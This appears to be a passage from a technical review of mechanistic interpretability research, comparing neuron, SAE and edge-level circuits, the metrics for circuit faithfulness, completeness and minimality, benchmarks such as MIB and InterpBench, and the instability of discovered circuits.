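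The difference matters because each neuron writes a fixed vector that is spread over the whole stream. In a stream with four dimensions, for example, a neuron might write (1, −1, 1, −1) times its activation. A circuit made of neurons can include this contribution with one node, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs four, each of which also carries what every other neuron wrote there. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 output coordinates in each layer. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that their result arises because this pushes training to line up useful distinctions with individual neurons, a pressure that doesn't apply to output coordinates.

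They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on the subject-verb agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues. The benchmark's four sentence types range from a simple subject, such as "The parents", to sentences where another noun comes between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". Each prompt has a counterfactual that switches the subject between singular and plural, and the output measure is the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each sentence type, the team scored nodes on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

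Each circuit's faithfulness was measured under mean ablation, with an ideal score of 1. Completeness was measured by ablating the circuit itself and checking that the behaviour disappeared, so the ideal score is 0. When integrated gradients was used to find the circuits, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

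Switching to relevance patching (RelP), which alters the backward pass, closed that gap. About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, each of which can also appear at several positions, were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP affects only the search, and the final tests ran on the original model.

The count may even favor the SAE circuits, because the search could include error terms as nodes, as in Marks and colleagues' work. One error node holds everything the SAE missed at its place in the model, and neuron circuits have no such nodes. Neurons also did well when the search had no counterfactual prompts and measured each activation against zero. In two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters), neuron circuits were again far smaller than MLP-output circuits and close in size to SAE circuits. Using wider SAEs made little difference.

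This is the strongest evidence that ordinary models have small neuron circuits, but subject-verb agreement is a narrow behaviour and the circuits cover only MLP layers. Attention heads keep working normally during the test, so the circuit doesn't explain how the subject's number reaches the verb's position. The circuits also have many connections despite having few nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can have up to 500,000 edges between them, the best method needed roughly 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. That is too many for anyone to read, even though 200 nodes are few enough to list. Gao and colleagues' 16-fold figure counts edges, so a small number of nodes in a dense model doesn't directly contradict it.

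The neurons are only partly interpretable. Arora and colleagues inspected the circuit for sentences like the one about secretaries. At the subject position, the highest-scoring neuron fires negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they". It fires positively, though less cleanly, on plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both patterns relate to grammatical number, but the automatic description of the neuron's negative activations mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts". Another neuron in the circuit fires on plural nouns in several languages.

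### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known case that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores, after excluding 12 by hand. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

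The groups match the ones from the transcoder study, although the model and the units are different. The match is weaker evidence because a person chose the 23 neurons with those descriptions in view. The team therefore multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked the model's answer. This changed the top answer for every group except the "state" group, five of the six in total. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

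Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of a set of 50 such questions. This shows that a single neuron can control a step of reasoning, but the six-group explanation does not cover the remaining 234 high-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

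They also dispute Ameisen and colleagues' neuron baseline, which discarded neurons with low activations before building the graph. A weakly active neuron can still have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. A fairer test would have replaced the transcoder's features with neurons and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

### Studying neurons one at a time

In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and at Anthropic published broader defences of neurons as units. Most of their evidence concerns what individual neurons do rather than which neurons make up the circuit for a behaviour.

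The first and most sweeping claim came from Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because each sign can have its own meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

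Cammarata also reinterprets the classic evidence for superposition, which came from image models. In a 2020 study that Cammarata co-authored, the image classifier InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car detector over several unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example. After changes to the architecture, but not to the size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. According to the essay, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has usually expanded from one idea. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

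The retraining result suggests that crowding wasn't the main cause of the mess in InceptionV1, since the model stayed the same size. It doesn't establish whether the same is true of language models, where the only evidence is the audits.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

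To find out what those strong activations are for, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, although the team accepts that some neurons do have several meanings. The circuits in this work cover only the local connections around each neuron, so they don't show how many neurons a whole behaviour needs.

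The third test was of written descriptions, which AI agents produced by running experiments on each neuron. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make a neuron fire strongly from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is much easier than distinguishing them from near misses. A simulation based on the description undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron, in the range where it fires strongly. This result is the hardest to get by luck, because the simulated values have to work inside the model. New text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

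In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to the model's output, since earlier studies had mostly looked at what makes it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. To translate that vector into words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map fit by averaging gradients over many token positions.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is much more favourable than the older ones partly because it measures something different. The older test would have counted the "John" neuron as having two meanings, and anyone who wants to predict when it will fire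 still needs to know both.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the J-lens's average, and they propose a corrected version.

Two other findings by Shone and Dunlap matter more for circuits. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which should make connections between distant layers easier to interpret. They also usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the recall is readable but spread out. A pruned circuit for such a fact could be small simply because the search discarded the alternatives.

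Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as tools in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods. These results show that neurons can be useful without extra training, but the tests covered single neurons and small selections, not circuits.

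### Whether clean neurons mean small circuits

A model could have perfectly readable neurons and still use 50,000 of them for one behaviour. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured something close to this. The post takes Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and asks how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000:

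| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't contradict a 200-neuron circuit for agreement, because that circuit was measured differently. Arora and colleagues replaced the remaining neurons with their averages and scored only the choice between two verb forms. The 2.9% budget covers everything the model does to predict a token of ordinary text, with the missing neurons set to zero. The numbers still show that "sparse" can describe a falling share of neurons while the amount left to interpret keeps growing.

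Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons kept excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the ablation left intact. When inneratom-ai includes the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. The 2.9% rise in loss isn't trivial either. As Bushnaq argued about SAEs, a small increase in a low loss can undo the benefit of a lot of training.

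Some of the apparent order may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the same tokens instead. The post doesn't report this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

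In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what Goodfire's prompts and documents contained, since interpretability is meant to explain behaviour that nobody expected. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The transcoder graphs failed on scrambled text because the dictionary couldn't reconstruct it. A neuron circuit would have no error nodes on such a prompt, because neurons have no reconstruction error, but neuron descriptions based on ordinary text might not fit what the neurons do there.

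## How a circuit is scored, and how the methods rank

A circuit, such as a list of 200 neurons or 400 edges, is a hypothesis about the model that researchers test in three main ways. They check whether the circuit performs the task without the rest of the model (faithfulness), whether the model fails without the circuit (completeness), and whether every part of the circuit is needed (minimality). Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by all three. Benchmarks that rank search methods rely mainly on faithfulness.

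### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual formula for faithfulness places the circuit on a scale between two reference points:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the output measure, usually the average logit difference. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

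The lower reference point depends on the ablation. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on IOI and the counterfactual prompt swaps the two roles, so the empty circuit scores −3.5. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 has no preference between the names, yet its faithfulness is 0.5. If the replacement values come from prompts with unrelated names, the empty circuit scores about 0 and so does the same circuit. The scale also has no upper limit, because a circuit without the components that lower the right answer can beat the full model. (The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with nothing subtracted.)

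Averages can also hide differences between the circuit and the model on individual prompts. If the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 6 and 0, the averages match and faithfulness is 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) therefore proposes a statistical test of whether the circuit does as well as the model on randomly drawn inputs.

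The same formula can measure completeness. If the circuit is complete, the faithfulness of its complement, $f(M \setminus C)$, should be near 0. A circuit with only one of two interchangeable heads fails this test, because its complement also scores 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds the stricter condition that the complement's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's. A complement that fails on average but does slightly better on the prompts the model finds easy would violate this condition, since it still contains something relevant to the task.

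Minimality is harder to define, because a backup head may contribute nothing until the heads it backs up are gone. Wang and colleagues count a head $v$ as necessary if there is some set $K$ of other circuit heads for which

$$\left| F\big(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

is large, where $F$ is the average logit difference. For a backup name mover, $K$ can be the three name movers. A circuit can pass this test without being the smallest one that works, since a different set of heads might do the same job with fewer.

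The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "large". *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets a threshold by adding random edges to the circuit and comparing the effect of removing one of them with the effect of removing an original circuit edge. A circuit edge is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing a random one. The test needs a correction when it covers many edges, because with 400 edges and a 5% error rate for each, about 20 would give a false result by chance.

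### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which parts matter, but not whether a researcher has described their roles correctly. If someone claims that a head signals the position of the repeated name when it actually signals the name itself, the mistake doesn't change the circuit's faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests the description. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe it as a way to evaluate claims about what information is present at each part of a model and how the model combines it.

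The method treats an explanation as a statement about which activations are interchangeable. An experimenter works back from the output and replaces activations according to the hypothesis:

1. If the hypothesis calls a part irrelevant, its activation can come from any random prompt.
2. If the hypothesis says that a part carries one piece of information, its activation comes from a different prompt that agrees on that piece and may differ in everything else.
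3. The experimenter makes these replacements together and measures how much of the original performance survives.

To test the claim that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry only the position of the repeated name, an experimenter would replace their activations with those from a sentence about other people in which the repeated name first occurs at the same position. The logit difference should then drop from about 3.3 to about 2.3, according to the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, in which position contributes 2.31 and the name 0.99. This drop would show that the claim is incomplete, which ordinary ablation of everything outside the circuit would never have revealed.

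A common score is the share of loss recovered. If a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 4.0 with everything resampled but only to 2.5 when the model is scrubbed, the hypothesis recovers 1.5 of the 2.0 difference, or 75%. Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine explanations of how a small language model does induction and how another small model recognises balanced parentheses.

However, a high score doesn't make an explanation useful. The hypothesis that every part matters and carries everything about the prompt allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss and explains nothing. The method also needs a person to write down what each part does. An automatic search returns only a list of parts, which supports little more than step 1. This is one reason comparisons between search methods use weaker tests.

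### Counting size when the units differ

Faithfulness means little without the circuit's size, since the full model always scores 1. But one method may return whole heads, another edges, and a third a few dimensions of a layer's output. In their benchmark, MIB, Mueller and colleagues convert all of these to a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

$N_u$ is the set of neurons in the sending component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. If the circuit keeps 192 of a component's 768 neurons, an edge from that component counts as a quarter of an edge. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges. The benchmark then divides the total by the number of possible edges.

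This rule makes node-level circuits look larger. In GPT-2 small, the token encoding feeds all 445 receiver inputs, so including it as a node adds 445 edges, or 1.4% of the graph. An edge-level circuit might need only one of them. "Neuron" here means any single dimension of a hidden vector, including the MLP output coordinates that Arora and colleagues distinguish from real neurons.

Dividing a circuit's edge count by the number of possible edges works for comparing methods on one model, but not for comparing models. One percent of GPT-2 small's graph is about 325 edges, while one percent of CodeLlama-13B's is about 39,000. For a weight-sparse model, the percentage also depends on whether weights held at zero count as possible edges. If a model has a million weights and only 1,000 are nonzero, a 100-edge circuit is 10% of the nonzero weights but 0.01% of all the weights. Gao and colleagues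 avoid the problem by comparing absolute edge counts.

### One number for a whole method

A search method that ranks edges produces circuits of every size, so a single faithfulness score doesn't describe it. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against the share $k$ of edges in the circuit and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk .$$

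The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both areas from nine circuits that contain between 0.1% and 50% of the edges.

Suppose a method's faithfulness is 0.5 with almost no edges, 1 with half of them and 1 with all of them, with straight lines connecting these points. The first half of the curve averages 0.75 and the second half 1, so CPR is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, which is 0.125. The two scores add up to 1 here only because the curve never rises above 1. If another method scores 1, 2 and 1 at the same sizes, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5, so it ranks above the first method on CPR, where higher is better, but below it on CMD, where lower is better.

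CPR and CMD reflect two meanings of "circuit" that Mueller and colleagues found in earlier work. Some researchers want the parts that make the model good at the task, and CPR suits that aim. Others want the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, so a circuit that does twice as well as the model is wrong for their purpose. CMD is better suited to the comparisons between ordinary and altered models, to the extent that their purpose is to explain what each model does.

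*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for scoring edges correctly. Methods usually rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a method that correctly finds strong negative components includes them in its small circuits. Those circuits then have low faithfulness, which gives the method a bad CMD. This is a reasonable objection to using CMD to grade the scores, but low faithfulness is a real fault when grading the circuits themselves, and the remedy is to choose edges differently after scoring.

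Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. They are areas over the share of edges on a linear scale, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 3% of the edges and then matched the model perfectly would have a CMD of 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 3% is about 975 edges. The published IOI circuits from mask learning have 385 edges, so a good CMD is weak evidence that a method can find circuits that small.

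### Models whose circuits are known

To check whether a circuit is the right one, researchers need models whose circuits they know in advance. Faithfulness can't settle the question, and the hand-found circuits that Conmy and colleagues used as a reference may contain errors and gaps.

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that builds such models. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language designed for the operations a transformer can perform, and the compiler converts it into the weights of a transformer. The structure is known exactly because the weights are compiled rather than trained.

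The resulting models are unusual, though, in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features overlap. A search method could do well on them by exploiting the zeros. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they use only hard attention, often have more layers than the program needs, and have a much larger embedding dimension than real transformers.

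*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduces more realistic models trained to follow known circuits. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training builds on interchange interventions, another name for activation patching between two inputs. The team assigns each step of the known circuit to a head or MLP layer in the model. During training, they make the same swap in the circuit and the model, and penalise the model if its output differs from the circuit's.

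Penalizing wrong answers and wrong responses to swaps isn't enough, because the unassigned components can still do anything that cancels out. If the assigned component correctly computes $3x + 2$, two unassigned components could add $x$ and $-x$ without affecting any answer. With $x = 2$, the output is 8. But replacing the first unassigned component's value with its value from $x = 5$ changes the output to 8 + 5 − 2 = 11, so that component affects the output although it isn't in the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a third penalty, which applies whenever swapping an unassigned component changes the output. They continued training until the models passed both kinds of swap test on all validation inputs.

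Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that InterpBench models are better stand-ins for ordinarily trained transformers than compiled models are. First, the weights of one InterpBench model are distributed much more like those of an ordinary transformer than a compiled model's weights are. Second, they ran ACDC on all three kinds of model for 11 tasks, ablated the nodes it rejected at different thresholds, and measured accuracy. The InterpBench models' results correlated more closely with the ordinary models' results than the compiled models' results did.

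But ordinary models of this size are also unlike a language model. Each performs one algorithm and has too few features for superposition to appear. The known circuits consist of heads and MLP layers, so they can't be used to test methods that search over neurons. The training also discourages the backup heads that cause problems in GPT-2 small, because it penalises any component that restores the old answer after a swap. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation instead of the kind of replacement used in training, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

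Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 models in their main evaluation, measuring how well each method separates true edges from false ones. Their score, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random true edge above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing with switches on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Plain EAP did poorly. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) did not differ significantly from ACDC, although 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference.

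The team found that gradients in these models were very small, which may explain why EAP and subnetwork probing struggled. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' argument that the benchmark is a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails here can't be trusted on large models. The argument assumes that the small models are easier in every respect, but tiny gradients make them harder for methods that rely on gradients.

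### What the MIB results show

MIB uses one InterpBench model and four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder version. Mueller and colleagues include only the model-task pairs in which the model is at least 75% accurate.

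Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reprint the main baseline scores. These are CMD values for six of the eleven combinations, so lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC easy, Llama | ARC hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
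| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The random control has a CMD of 0.75, the score a method would get if its circuits did nothing until they contained half the edges and then improved steadily to a perfect match. Choosing edges at random is therefore almost useless, even for large circuits, and every serious method does far better.

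Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients (EAP-IG) improve on plain attribution patching (EAP) and that counterfactual replacements work better than the alternatives. They also report that uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's mask-learning method, performs well. EAP-IG's advantage varies by model and task. It cuts CMD from 0.15 to 0.02 or less on IOI in Qwen, but plain EAP has the lower CMD for Llama on multiple-choice and harder ARC questions. The multiple-choice task has only 50 test prompts, so small gaps there may be noise.

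EAP-IG leads more clearly on CPR. The version with blended inputs raises the IOI score from 1.29 to 3.20 in Gemma and from 0.85 to 2.08 in Llama. These are large gains if the goal is a circuit that performs the task well. But a CPR of 3.20 means the circuits' advantage over the empty circuit is, on average, more than three times the full model's. Conmy and colleagues had decided against using logit difference as a search target for this reason.

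Node-level circuits did much worse than edge-level ones. Node attribution patching with counterfactual values had a CPR between 0.26 and 0.30 on seven of the eleven combinations. A method whose circuits did nothing until they held half the edges, then improved steadily, would score 0.25. Node-level circuits score low partly because the edge count includes a node's connections even when the task doesn't need them. The exceptions include multiple choice in Llama, where the node method scored 1.69 and plain EAP scored 1.00.

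The known circuit gives a different ranking:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 |

EAP had a worse CMD with mean ablation than with counterfactual values on every language-model task, but here it ranks the true edges slightly better with mean ablation. The two forms of EAP-IG, which have almost the same CMD for IOI, come first and last among the serious methods. This is one small, unusual model, so the order shouldn't count for much, but it does show that ranking methods by faithfulness can give a different order from ranking them by whether they find the correct circuit.

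MIB's second track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. An experimenter swaps the supposed variable between two prompts and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space from examples, did best overall. For the variable that holds the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma, it averaged 95% accuracy, compared with 84% for masks over ordinary dimensions and 73% for masks over SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than ordinary dimensions for this purpose, which adds to the doubts about using learned features as units of analysis.

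### The 2025 shared task and later entries

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to beat these baselines. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang et al., 2025) combines existing methods. One version averages the edge scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Another starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores and refines them. A hybrid that averages all four sets of scores achieved the best CPR on the three model-task combinations tested. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact edge patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The tests covered only the two smallest language models, so they don't show whether the gain holds for Llama.

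Nikankin and colleagues kept the existing scores and changed how edges are selected. They noticed that an edge can have a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. Their method resamples the training data and discards edges whose sign is unstable. It reserves a fixed share of the circuit for the top positive edges and fills the rest with the edges that have the largest absolute scores. This addresses the objection to CMD, because strong negative edges no longer displace the positive ones. The method then assembles the circuit with an optimisation procedure instead of the usual greedy selection.

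Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD scores, which were 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen. But on multiple choice in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A third entry, from Brunello and colleagues, scores complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen.

Most of the gains on CMD are only a hundredth or two. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. They also didn't compare running times, so the scores don't reflect how much longer an ensemble of four methods may take than a method that needs three passes.

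The track for locating variables had one entrant, from Hirlimann and colleagues, who added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised average accuracy on the variable for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. A mask with enough switches can also find variables that aren't there.

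In January 2026, Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching (RelP) on the benchmark's five Llama 3.1 tasks, averaging over three random seeds. Compared with the scores in the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. It had already produced smaller neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in the same model, so changing the backward pass helps with both neurons and edges. A study that uses plain EAP on its dense baseline may therefore report a larger circuit than necessary.

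## Why discovered circuits can be unstable, ambiguous or misleading

Benchmarks compare search methods, but a method's good average score doesn't show that a particular circuit it finds is right. The same circuit can score well or badly depending on the details of the test, and a small change to the prompts or settings can produce a different circuit.

### How the test changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes in procedure and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

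Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by keeping whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced every connection outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, even though this test fits the original description best. Scores fell when they took replacement values from individual three-name sentences instead of an average, and when they ignored the token positions at which each head is supposed to act.

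A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and averaging the percentages instead gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

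A few faithfulness scores on single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* attributes such extremes to the formula rather than the circuit. The formula divides by how much the model's own output changes when the prompt is changed, so a modest gap between the circuit and the model becomes a huge percentage when that change is close to zero. If the model's logit difference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 1, the score is 10,000%, although the gap is less than 1 logit. In two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst scores came from prompts with weak responses, where the absolute gap tended to be smaller. Weak responses explain the outliers, but not why the median score depends on the procedure.

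No single procedure for finding circuits is correct, as illustrated by a tiny compiled transformer that calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. The only useful information that one edge gives an attention head is token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with its value from another prompt (counterfactual replacement) therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the model, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had compared the results of search methods that used counterfactual replacement with a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation, so the methods seemed to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference, all three methods perfectly recovered the reference circuits of this model and one other.

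They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. For IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names.

Tests also differ in whether they keep only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the difference in five Pythia models. In the largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of one set of edges was 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing edge.

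These choices affect circuit size as well as scores. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports ACDC runs on IOI in GPT-2 small with the same threshold and two replacement values. The circuits averaged 353 edges with counterfactual values and 2,195 with zeros, at similar accuracy. This sixfold difference within one model is substantial relative to the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report between models.

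### Different samples and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from limited data. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. A search averages these effects over a sample of prompts and keeps the edges above a cut-off, so an edge near the cut-off may be kept with one sample and dropped with the next.

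To measure this, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed (bootstrapping), and ran the whole search on each one. They did this for three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than) in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 400 edges each that share 200 have an index of 200/600, or 0.33.

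Circuits varied widely under nearly every change tested, including new samples, paraphrased prompts and different ways of averaging. Gradient estimates were only part of the reason, because edge effects in GPT-2 small still varied a lot between IOI prompts when measured exactly for every edge and prompt.

Settings with no bearing on the task can also change which circuit is found. ACDC normally tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, but the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept everything else fixed, only 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run.

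One response is to improve the estimates. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope along the path between the two prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), which multiplies each slope by the change that occurs at that point on the path:

$$s_{\mathrm{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (a^{k+1} - a^{k}) \cdot \nabla_a m(x^k).$$

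Here $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of the $K$ steps, $a^k$ is the activation at that point, and $m$ is the output measure. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4, with a slope of 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's slope, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. This is lower because most of the change happened while the slope was small.

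The paper tested both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, in four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, with similar faithfulness. Better scoring therefore removes only some of the instability.

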